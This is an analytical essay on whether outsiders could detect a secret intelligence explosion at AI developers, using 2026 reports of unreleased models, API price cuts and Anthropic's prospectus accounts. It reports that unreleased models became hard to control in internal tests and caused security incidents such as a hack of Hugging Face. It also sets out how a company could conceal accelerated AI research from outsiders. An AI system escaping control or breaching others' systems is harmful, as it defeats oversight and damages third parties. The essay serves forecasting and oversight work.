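In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

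OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the responses Mills printed, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

None of this was visible in public models. The leading developers' public models were still about equally capable that autumn, and the frontier was roughly on trend. An outsider would have concluded that no company had pulled away and that progress was fast but ordinary. It may still be true that no company has pulled away, since both companies reportedly have much stronger models, but the conclusion that progress was ordinary looks much less secure.

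Other evidence was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of proofs. According to Mills, unreleased models also caused several security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A developer that wanted secrecy could withhold a proof more easily than it could conceal an incident that affected another company.

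The report is good evidence of a large gap between internal and public models, because so many sources described it and the companies did not deny it. It is weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. Mills lists AI research among the fields where the models had advanced rapidly, but does not report that AI systems' own research caused the advance. She names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind it, which human researchers could have scaled up themselves.

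### The choice between selling and withholding

A developer that sells its best model earns revenue from it immediately and finds it easier to raise money and recruit. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. Dianne Na Penn, who led product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. The timing is consistent with both this explanation and a commercial motive.

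Developers have more reason to sell access to a strong model when rivals are close behind. Exclusive use ends when another developer releases an equally good model, and in early 2026 even open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier. A developer that still keeps its model internal after rivals have caught up loses sales and gains little in return.

Delaney and Acharya argue that the incentive to withhold will nevertheless grow, because once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, its developer has little reason to give competitors the same tool. But a developer that sells a model can still use it for its own research, so withholding adds to its advantage mainly by keeping the model from rivals, though it may also free up chips.

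How much rivals lose when a developer withholds a model depends on how good their own models are. As an invented example, suppose the leader's model speeds up research by 50 percent and a rival's own model speeds it up by 40 percent. If the rival bought access to the leader's model, its research would go only 7 percent faster. If the leader's model instead tripled the speed of research, buying access would more than double the rival's pace. Withholding a model therefore gives a developer little advantage when rivals are close behind and a large one when it is far ahead, which is when outsiders would most need to see the model.

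Selling a model also lets rivals train on its outputs. Anthropic addressed this risk by adding an anti-distillation filter to Fable 5 rather than withholding it from the market. Governments can also override a developer's decision about whether to sell. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners around the time of the June order. The order to Anthropic applied even to its own foreign employees, so a model kept inside the company may still be subject to such controls.

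Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits withholding a model for safety better than withholding it for competitive advantage. A company that fears misuse has reason to announce the model, let defenders and outside testers use it, and release it once the safeguards work. Anthropic did all three. Its partners included Google, a direct competitor, though only for security work. The areas Anthropic blocked with its filters on Fable 5 also did not include AI research, which a company intent on protecting a research lead would have restricted first because it is the ability most relevant to recursive self-improvement.

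However, a company that withholds a model for safety reasons can still use it internally. Anthropic's researchers had Mythos Preview throughout the weeks when its customers did not, and if safety fears keep the models of November 2026 off the market, staff at both companies could use them to build the next generation. A company could also use safety as a pretext for withholding a model. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a company could announce that its new model cheats too much to be sold.

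Withholding a model is weak evidence of acceleration on its own, because security fears, high running costs or government orders can lead a company to do it even when its research is progressing at the usual pace. It is stronger evidence if the company sets no conditions for release, or if the gap between its internal and public models grows with each new internal model. Outsiders can check for release conditions themselves, but they need the cooperation of the company or its staff to measure the gap.

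### Whether an intelligence explosion could stay secret

Participants at a workshop held by Toner and colleagues broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible, but differed widely on how likely it is. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside those companies.

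*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* makes the most detailed case that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. Large projects leak because many people have to know about them. AI workers would make leaks less likely, because they can't leave the building and their employer can record everything they write and erase their memories. A small team of scientists could direct thousands of them, and the company could move its other employees to unrelated projects to avoid a wave of departures that would attract attention. If the explosion took only a few months, it might be over before outsiders responded. The essay still rates a secret explosion as somewhat unlikely, because staff might talk, the company would need capital, and its data centres would be visible.

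The record on whether staff leak is mixed. In February and March 2026 well over a hundred employees, and some customers, knew about Mythos Preview, yet the news came out through a software setting. In November more than two dozen people talked to a reporter. This may be because the company was about to announce the model anyway in spring, whereas in November some of those who spoke feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An intelligence explosion would presumably alarm many employees, so the November episode suggests that developers would struggle to keep one secret for long, at least while they need large human workforces. They still did in spring 2026, when only one of 18 people Anthropic surveyed for the system card thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

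The essay anticipated a further weakness of staff warnings. If an employee announced that AI was massively speeding up research, many people would dismiss it as more hype. The November sources were numerous enough to be credible, but "far more powerful" is too vague for a forecaster to tell whether the hidden models are six months or three years ahead of the trend.

Capital constrains a long explosion more than a short one. The essay's guesses at the cost range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a central range of $10 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, so private investors could have funded the lower half of that central range even then. A company could also fund itself by selling weaker models, as Anthropic did in spring 2026 when it sold its Opus models while its own staff used Mythos Preview. But that period lasted only fifteen weeks, and a company whose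 public models lagged for a year would probably lose customers to its rivals and face questions from investors.

Data centres are hard to hide, and satellite images show them under construction, but they played no part in exposing Mythos Preview or the models of November 2026. A data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs research agents, and a company would have built most of its data centres before an explosion began. Anthropic makes a similar point about verifying a pause in AI development, calling training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Someone might notice that a company had far more computing power than its public models required. According to the essay, this would be very difficult, because it would require knowing how much computing power each model needs and how heavily customers use it. A company in the middle of an explosion could also sell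 small, efficient models that match its rivals' best, leaving most of its chips free for research.

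## API prices: the cuts of July to October 2026

A developer that withholds its best model usually still sells weaker ones at public prices. In the summer and autumn of 2026, those prices fell fast. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of its three GPT-5.6 models, by 80 percent. By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling models close to their best for less than half the price. Developers could afford such cuts if their AI systems were finding far more efficient ways to run AI, but they could also make them in an ordinary price war.

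### The price changes

AI developers charge separately for input (the text a customer sends), output (the text the model generates) and cached input (text the model processed earlier in a conversation and can reuse with less computation). The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 30.00 |
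| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 2.50 | 0.25 | 15.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 5.00 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, after the cut | 2.00 | 0.20 | 12.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | 4.00 | 0.40 | 20.00 |
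| 1 September | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 10.00 | 0.25 | 50.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

The developers' own pages confirm the main cuts. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced the July prices, OpenAI's price table lists the first three GPT-6 models, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives that model's price. The old GPT-5.6 prices appear in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The information on Sonnet 5 and several of the dates come from a timeline Woolf compiled in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026).

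OpenAI first cut Luna's price three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), while developers often wait months. After the second cut in September, the price of the Luna line had fallen by 90 percent for input and 92 percent for output in under three months. GPT-6 Sol was priced at half its predecessor's promotional price, and 60 to 67 percent below its predecessor's regular price.

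A later list of OpenAI's rates adds GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 for input and $5 for output. The Terra model sold in August cost twice as much for input and more than twice as much for output.

### Why prices fell

OpenAI attributed the July cut to efficiency. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which five of its engineers wrote the day before the cut, describes savings that GPT-5.6 Sol helped find. Sol rewrote kernels, the low-level code that runs on the chips. This and other kernel work lowered the cost of serving customers by 20 percent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on its own draft model, a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large one only has to check them. The improved draft model raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

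In this case AI made AI cheaper to run, in a process that people directed. This is an instance of the feedback that recursive self-improvement needs, and OpenAI expects it to strengthen. But outsiders know of it because the engineers described it, and could not have inferred it from the price alone. The published savings are also too small to explain the price. A 20 percent lower cost, combined with 15 percent more tokens from the same chips, reduces the cost per token by about 30 percent. For an 80 percent reduction, other improvements would have had to remove about 70 percent of the remaining cost. The engineers say that distributing requests better among chips reduced costs "dramatically", but they give no number. Moreover, the draft-model gain was for Sol, whose price OpenAI left unchanged in July.

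Luna's launch price may have been too high. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.6 Luna*, describes the model as roughly the successor to the "nano" models of earlier GPT-5 families, and lists GPT-5.4 nano at $0.20 and $1.25. Luna started at about five times that price, and the cut brought it back to almost exactly the same level. Customers got a much better model for the money, but the 80 percent cut mostly reversed the increase OpenAI had made five weeks earlier.

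Competition gave OpenAI a reason to cut its prices. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its open-weight V4 Flash in April at $0.14 and $0.28. Woolf points out that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, Luna at its old price would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. Programmers can try a different model by changing one setting, so a small model that costs more than an equivalent can easily lose customers. Axios also cites pressure from Chinese open-weight models, along with OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic.

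Others saw the cuts as competition for customers between the large developers. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described the releases of 22 September, which came within hours of each other, as part of a price war. *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, argued that Chinese open models had won market share with better value and forced American developers to compete on price as well. The price lists support this reading. Anthropic set the cached-input price of Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of its input price. A week later, OpenAI halved the cached-input price of its Sol line, which brought it to the same 5 percent.

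Efficiency probably explains more of Anthropic's September cut, which was smaller. Woolf quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. 吕 reports that the new model generates text more than 30 percent faster. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that OpenAI also cited better inference and caching for its September prices. Neither company published its cost per token, so outsiders cannot tell how much of either cut came out of its margin.

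### Three quantities that people call "the price of AI"

The price per token is the easiest measure to look up but the least informative, partly because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical token prices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Customers' bills can also fall while the headline price stays the same. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's token prices of $10 and $50, but Anthropic cut the cached-input price by 75 percent.

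How much the Fable 5.1 change saved depends on how much of a bill is cached input. Woolf puts the share at 96 to 99 percent for coding agents and the saving at 70 to 75 percent. This looks too high, because cached tokens are numerous but cost very little each. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5.5 allow a rough check. The company cut its input and output prices by 20 percent and its cached-input price by 60 percent, and estimates that typical work costs about 40 percent less. Since 40 is halfway between 20 and 60, cached input can make up at most about half of a typical bill. With that share, the Fable 5.1 change saved up to 37 percent, which is still a large cut for a model whose main prices did not change.

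The second quantity is the cost of a fixed level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI holds a benchmark score constant and tracks the cost of reaching it as new models appear. It estimates that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate for a single test can differ greatly from this overall rate. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents, which is more than 80-fold a year. The benchmarks' weaknesses also affect the estimates.

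By this measure the Luna cut was unremarkable. OpenAI says that Luna, at its new price, performs like the frontier models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of their cost per task. That is about a 17-fold fall in a year, a little faster than Epoch AI's estimate. At Luna's launch price the figure would have been about 30%, only a threefold fall. An outsider tracking this measure would have seen Luna's price start well above the trend and then fall back to it.

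Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To estimate how much of the fall came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which any hosting company can offer, to reduce the influence of competition, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. If closed models improve at the same rate, cheaper hardware and thinner margins account for a further factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 a year.

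Only the threefold contribution from algorithmic progress would speed up directly if AI systems began to do better research. If algorithmic progress doubled its pace, so that two years' gains arrived in one, its contribution would rise from threefold to ninefold. The total would rise from 5–10 times a year to 15–30 times, provided developers passed on every saving. Published estimates for ordinary years already differ by up to a factor of 2.6, so a forecaster would need a long run of data from a single method to notice this threefold change in the yearly rate.

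The third quantity is the cost of using the best model on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was rising, because progress on hard benchmarks had come largely from models that cost more to run. List prices in 2026 fit that finding, though Anthropic's had fallen before they rose. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models from $15 and $75 to $5 and $25 in November 2025, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reported. Its best public model stayed at that price until June 2026, when Fable 5 arrived at $10 and $50. The price of OpenAI's best model rose from $5 and $30 to $10 and $50 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, in the middle of the same summer in which Luna's price fell by 90 percent.

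The performance of a new best model soon becomes available at a much lower price. GPT-6.1 Sol came out 26 days after Astra, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly matching Astra on coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. Three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced a model with the same performance on most work for 60 percent less per token. Within one month, the best model had become more expensive, while its level of performance had become much cheaper. Whether "AI prices" are falling too fast therefore depends on which of these prices is meant.

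### A cost advantage that the price hides

All three quantities start from what customers pay, and a developer doesn't have to charge what its model costs to run. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, each model costs $4 per million tokens to serve, and competition holds the price at $4. One developer's AI systems then find a way to serve its model for $0.40. If the company tells nobody, it can charge $3.99, which its rival can't match without losing money. The first developer keeps its customers, attracts the rival's, and earns $3.59 on every million tokens. Outsiders see the price fall by only one cent, even though the developer's costs have fallen by 90 percent.

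The rival's cost sets the price here. If the rival later discovers the same method, competition pushes the price down towards $0.40, and outsiders see a large cut just as the first developer loses its advantage. Large cuts by two companies in the same weeks, as in September 2026, fit shared savings better than a secret lead at one of them.

The example assumes that customers buy about the same amount whatever the price. If they buy far more when it falls, the developer may earn more by cutting deeply. Let $c$ be its cost and $\varepsilon$ the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1 percent. For a constant $\varepsilon$ above one, the most profitable price is

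$$p = c\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - 1}$$

as long as this is below the rival's $4. With a cost of $0.40, that happens whenever the elasticity exceeds about 1.11. At an elasticity of 2, the best price is $0.80, an 80 percent cut. The market would then buy about 25 times as many tokens as before, and the developer's profit would nearly triple despite the much smaller margin on each token.

The developer would need enough chips to serve them. Suppose the market bought 100 units at the old price and the developer supplied half. If the saving comes from needing a tenth of the chip time per token, its existing chips can now serve 500 units, and customers would buy that many at about $1.79. But if it reserves four fifths of those chips for research, it can serve only 100 units, and its best price is $3.99 again. A developer in the early stages of an intelligence explosion would have good reason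 to use its chips this way, which would hide the signal. With even fewer chips to spare, it could not replace its rival, and it would gain nothing by undercutting the old price because it already sold everything it could serve at that price.

A developer that cares more about market share than present profit might charge $1 per million tokens. It would still earn $0.60 per million, while its rival would lose $3 per million by matching the price. Outsiders would see a 75 percent cut, but a developer with no secret, whose costs were still $4, could also charge $1 and cover the loss with investors' money. Outsiders could not distinguish the two developers by price, though they might eventually be able to do so from reported profits.

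A developer can charge more for a better model even when the model costs less to run. Suppose a rival charges about $4 per million tokens, and customers get $6 more value from a million tokens of the developer's model. They will then pay up to about $10 for it. Research could therefore cut the cost of serving a million tokens from $4 to $0.40 while the price rises 150 percent, from $4 to $10.

### What convergence, a cut or a rise would suggest

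On 22 September, the two companies' best models both cost $10 and $50, and Opus 5.5 cost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) observed in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna* that the price war had reached only the models one level below the best. Matching list prices give no information about costs, because rivals can read each other's price lists and a developer with a secret advantage has good reason to match them. They are slight evidence against an acceleration in which a developer sells a model that customers find clearly better, since that developer could charge more. Price convergence has a likelihood ratio of about one for an acceleration that is narrow or that the developer keeps off the market.

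Sudden price cuts are too common to be strong evidence on their own. Anthropic's two-thirds cut in November 2025 was nearly as deep as Luna's, but no breakaway followed. OpenAI took first place on the ECI the next month and held it until June. A cut would be better evidence if it applied to a developer's best model, if quality held up, and if neither rivals nor companies hosting open-weight models could match it for about six months. The 2026 cuts did not meet these conditions. The cheapest models were small ones, which faced the most competition, and GPT-6 Sol was, in Woolf's judgement, so disappointing that OpenAI replaced it within a week.

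A sudden price rise deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an accelerating developer might have a better model to sell or fewer chips with which to serve customers. Most rises have more ordinary causes. The input price of OpenAI's best model doubled in September because the company had introduced a more capable class of model. Claude Mythos Preview's prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens reflected, at least in part, how expensive it was to serve. Willison noted that the price of GPT-5.6 Sol was due to rise 25 percent in November only because a promotion would end.

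An unannounced rise in the price of an existing model would be the most informative case, because no gain in quality could explain it. It would mean the developer was short of capacity for customers. But the shortage could still have an ordinary cause, such as growing demand. OpenAI's engineers wrote in July 2026 that demand for models was growing faster than capacity, in the same week that the company cut Luna's price by 80 percent.

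## Profit margins: what Anthropic's prospectus shows and hides

Two developers that charge the same price can have very different costs, and the difference should eventually appear in their profits. Outsiders had no official accounts for either Anthropic or OpenAI until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company must file this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it sells shares to the public. It includes a prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks to investors. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC, almost five months before investors could see the filing. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter accounts.

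### Revenue, computing costs and commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Its largest expense is "compute and infrastructure". Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company compares revenue with this expense in a measure it calls "compute efficiency". The table uses figures from the amended filing, as given in the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Most of the first-quarter figures come from subtraction.

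| 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −35% | about −12% |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 8% | 19% |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −3% | 15% |

Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research. Anthropic's adjusted version leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. The company's net loss for the nine months, $104.0 billion, is almost useless for judging its research or its prices. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. The shares Anthropic owed these investors became more valuable as its valuation rose,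 and accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

According to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic earned only about 40 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025. Over the next 15 months, revenue grew about 31-fold and compute spending only about sixfold, so the ratio improved fivefold. A training run costs the same however many customers use the model, so the ratio would have improved with sales even if the cost of serving each customer had not changed. A secret collapse in serving costs might produce roughly the same improvement.

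According to the amended filing, Anthropic also has about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of 30 September, and roughly half of the total is due before 2031. Tully counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion in the original filing and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount.

Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so chips that arrive in late 2026 reflect what the company expected in 2025. If its AI systems suddenly became much better researchers, it could not quickly get more chips through these contracts. It would have to divert chips from serving customers or rent extra ones at short notice. Within the compute bill, a sudden change of plan should therefore appear first in short-term rentals.

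### Which computing counts as serving customers

Calculating gross margin requires separating the cost of serving customers from all other costs. The cost of serving customers includes inference for paying customers, customer support and payment fees, but not training runs, experiments or researchers' salaries. Anthropic's compute expense includes both training new models and answering customers' requests. As Sacra points out, the ratio of revenue to compute therefore does not establish a gross margin. The ratio does not give research spending either, since much of that spending is in the same expense.

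Dividing the expense between serving customers and research takes judgement, because the same chips can do both. Suppose a group of chips costs $10 million a day. It serves customers for 14 hours, which brings in $20 million, and runs experiments for the other 10. The gross margin depends on how the developer divides the cost, even though the chips, customers and cash are the same either way. If it divides the cost by hours, serving costs $5.8 million and the margin is 71 percent. If it assigns the full $10 million to serving, on the grounds that it rented the chips to meet peak demand and research only uses the idle hours, the margin is 50 percent.

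AI that does research makes it harder to separate inference costs from research costs. Running a research agent is inference, because the model is already trained, but its purpose is research, so the spending belongs under research. A developer that reported "inference" and "training" separately could increase its automated research enormously without reporting higher training costs.

Outside estimates of Anthropic's margin vary widely. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put the second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. The accounts show that 52 percent of that quarter's revenue was left after paying for all compute, including research. PitchBook's figure was therefore too low unless other serving costs were large. They might have been, because more than 40 percent of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic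 does not disclose how much it pays each of them.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's profit margin at 85 percent after inference costs alone and 41 percent after all compute costs. 许, who reported on their discussion for a Chinese financial news site in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, warns that these margins are not interchangeable. If both describe the same period, serving customers takes 15 percent of revenue and all compute takes 59 percent, so only about a quarter of compute spending goes to serving customers. Diverting every chip its customers use to research would then increase Anthropic's research computing by at most about a third, and the company would lose its revenue.

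### Three causes traced through the accounts

A hypothetical example shows how well published accounts can distinguish between causes. A developer sells 100 units of tokens at a price of 1 each. It spends 30 on chips that serve customers, 40 on research chips and 20 on everything else, which leaves a profit of 10. Its contracts fix the total chip bill at 70. In the first scenario, a price war leads it to cut its price by a fifth to keep its customers. In the second, it secretly finds a way to halve its serving costs, keeps its price and gives the spare chips to research. In the third, it moves a third of its customers' chips to research, so it has fewer tokens to sell and customers bid the price up by a fifth.

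| | Start | Price war | Secret fall in serving costs | Customers' chips moved to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Price | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Revenue | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Serving compute | 30 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Research compute | 40 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Operating profit | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| Gross margin | 70% | 62.5% | 85% | 75% |
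| Operating margin | 10% | −12.5% | 10% | −12.5% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.43 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.14 |

The price war and the move of chips to research produce the same revenue, compute bill and loss. An investor who saw only those lines would read both as margin compression and would probably blame competition, the more familiar cause. The investor could tell them apart by gross margin, which falls in the price war and rises when the developer moves chips to research. In the second case operating margin still falls, because the company as a whole loses money even though each remaining customer is more profitable.

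The secret fall in serving costs does not change the developer's revenue, total compute or operating profit. It gives the developer 37.5 percent more computing power for research, which shows up only in its gross margin. If the developer had been able to cancel its spare chips, its operating margin would have jumped to 25 percent and investors would have noticed.

Even a full set of margins would not show why they changed. Gross margin could also rise while operating margin falls if a company carries out a large training run it planned a year earlier while its customers move to more profitable models. Token volumes would help more, because the developer that moves its chips sells a third fewer tokens, while the one in the price war sells as many as before.

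### Why Anthropic's margin fell in the third quarter

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company attributing the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges have nothing to do with AI progress, but without them the operating margin would have been about 8 percent, the same as in the second quarter. An outsider watching only that margin would have seen it fall suddenly, and the immediate cause was the donation matching.

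The adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, still fell from 19 to 15 percent, partly because of price competition. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. Adding back the $600 million would raise the third-quarter figure to $1.78, so lower prices explain about a sixth of the fall.

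The price Anthropic paid for chips could explain most of the rest. The company wrote that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was about 50 percent, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term rates instead of $5.0 billion, and revenue per dollar of compute would not have fallen. A premium that large is plausible in a year when developers were short of chips.

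Still, short-term rentals made up half of the quarter's compute bill, and a sudden increase in research would appear there. The accounts can't show whether the extra chips served customers or ran experiments. Customer demand is enough to explain the rentals, because usage grew by about half in three months and Anthropic had signed its long-term contracts well before it could have known about that growth. The quarter should therefore leave a forecast of an intelligence explosion roughly unchanged.

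Future margins will be harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing equipment directly, including through $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and it accounts for these leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. The change in contracts could therefore alter reported margins even if the chips do the same work.

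More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers move to new models quickly, so a developer that withheld its new models while its rivals kept releasing theirs would probably lose sales within two or three quarters, unless it kept selling improved versions of weaker models, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

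### What Anthropic told investors about AI that improves AI

The prospectus's text provides better evidence about self-improvement than its accounts do. In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, "we may imminently meet" the Responsible Scaling Policy threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Seven months earlier, the company had estimated that AI was less than doubling the speed of its overall progress.

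IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, translates more of the passage. Anthropic had determined that no existing model crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the underlying data. It also disclosed that it had been slow to notice large increases in the speed of its own research in the past, and might again notice only afterwards. This matters for every outside signal, because if a developer with complete access to its own records can miss an acceleration for a time, outsiders are unlikely to detect it from quarterly revenue.

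The warning could be advertising, as IT之家 suggests, since a prospectus also promotes the company. Anthropic also has a legal reason to exaggerate, because a company that has warned of a risk is harder to sue when the risk materialises. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages on risks for Anthropic, against 38 for SpaceX. But this warning is more specific than most, which are vague and undated. Anthropic said that a threshold it had already defined was imminent, and it added the warning within a week of the original filing. Anthropic would be considerably more likely to do this if its research was speeding up than if it was not.

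In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement. By his account, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. The prospectus supports part of this reading. Anthropic wrote that it increasingly relies on AI to speed up its own research, and that it is preparing for the risks of approaching recursive self-improvement.

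They don't support the equation if the term is used in Anthropic's own strict sense, which is full autonomy. The company wrote that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in control. "Core business plan" also describes Anthropic's research strategy better than its present business. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in 79 percent of revenue and subscriptions 21 percent. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models, and it hopes faster research will keep them worth buying.

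The warning about rivals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any technology company tells investors that it will suffer if competitors innovate faster. But it does reveal a motive, since a company that believes it must close the loop or lose to rivals has a reason to put research ahead of customers when chips are scarce. Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, beyond accepting outside evaluators, fits that belief.

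### What the law requires a company to disclose

US securities law does not require a company to announce every important fact. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors. A company breaks that rule if an omission makes its other statements misleading. The duty is wider when a company sells shares through a registration statement such as an S-1. Investors can then sue if the registration statement omitted a material fact that the rules required. Those rules require a company to describe its main risks and any known trend that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue or income.

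No rule specifically mentions internal research advances. A method that cut serving costs by 90 percent would probably count as a known trend, because it would soon affect income. It is much less clear whether a method that doubled the speed of research would count if no product were yet in sight, and a company could argue that a general warning about AI-accelerated research covers it. But courts have found it misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has, so Anthropic took a legal risk if any of its models had crossed the threshold by 2 November.

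Once its shares are trading, a company must report certain events within days, such as a major new contract or the departure of its chief executive. It does not have to report research results this way, so outsiders depend on periodic accounts, which arrive late and cover months at a time. Anthropic published its third-quarter figures 33 days after the quarter ended, so investors would have had to wait until 2 November to learn of a change that began on 1 July.

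Averaging over a quarter hides more than the reporting delay does. If Anthropic had moved a third of its customers' chips to research for all of September, with prices unchanged, it would have lost about a ninth of the quarter's revenue. Revenue would have grown about 31 percent from the previous quarter instead of 47 percent, which would have looked like a slowdown at a company still growing very fast.

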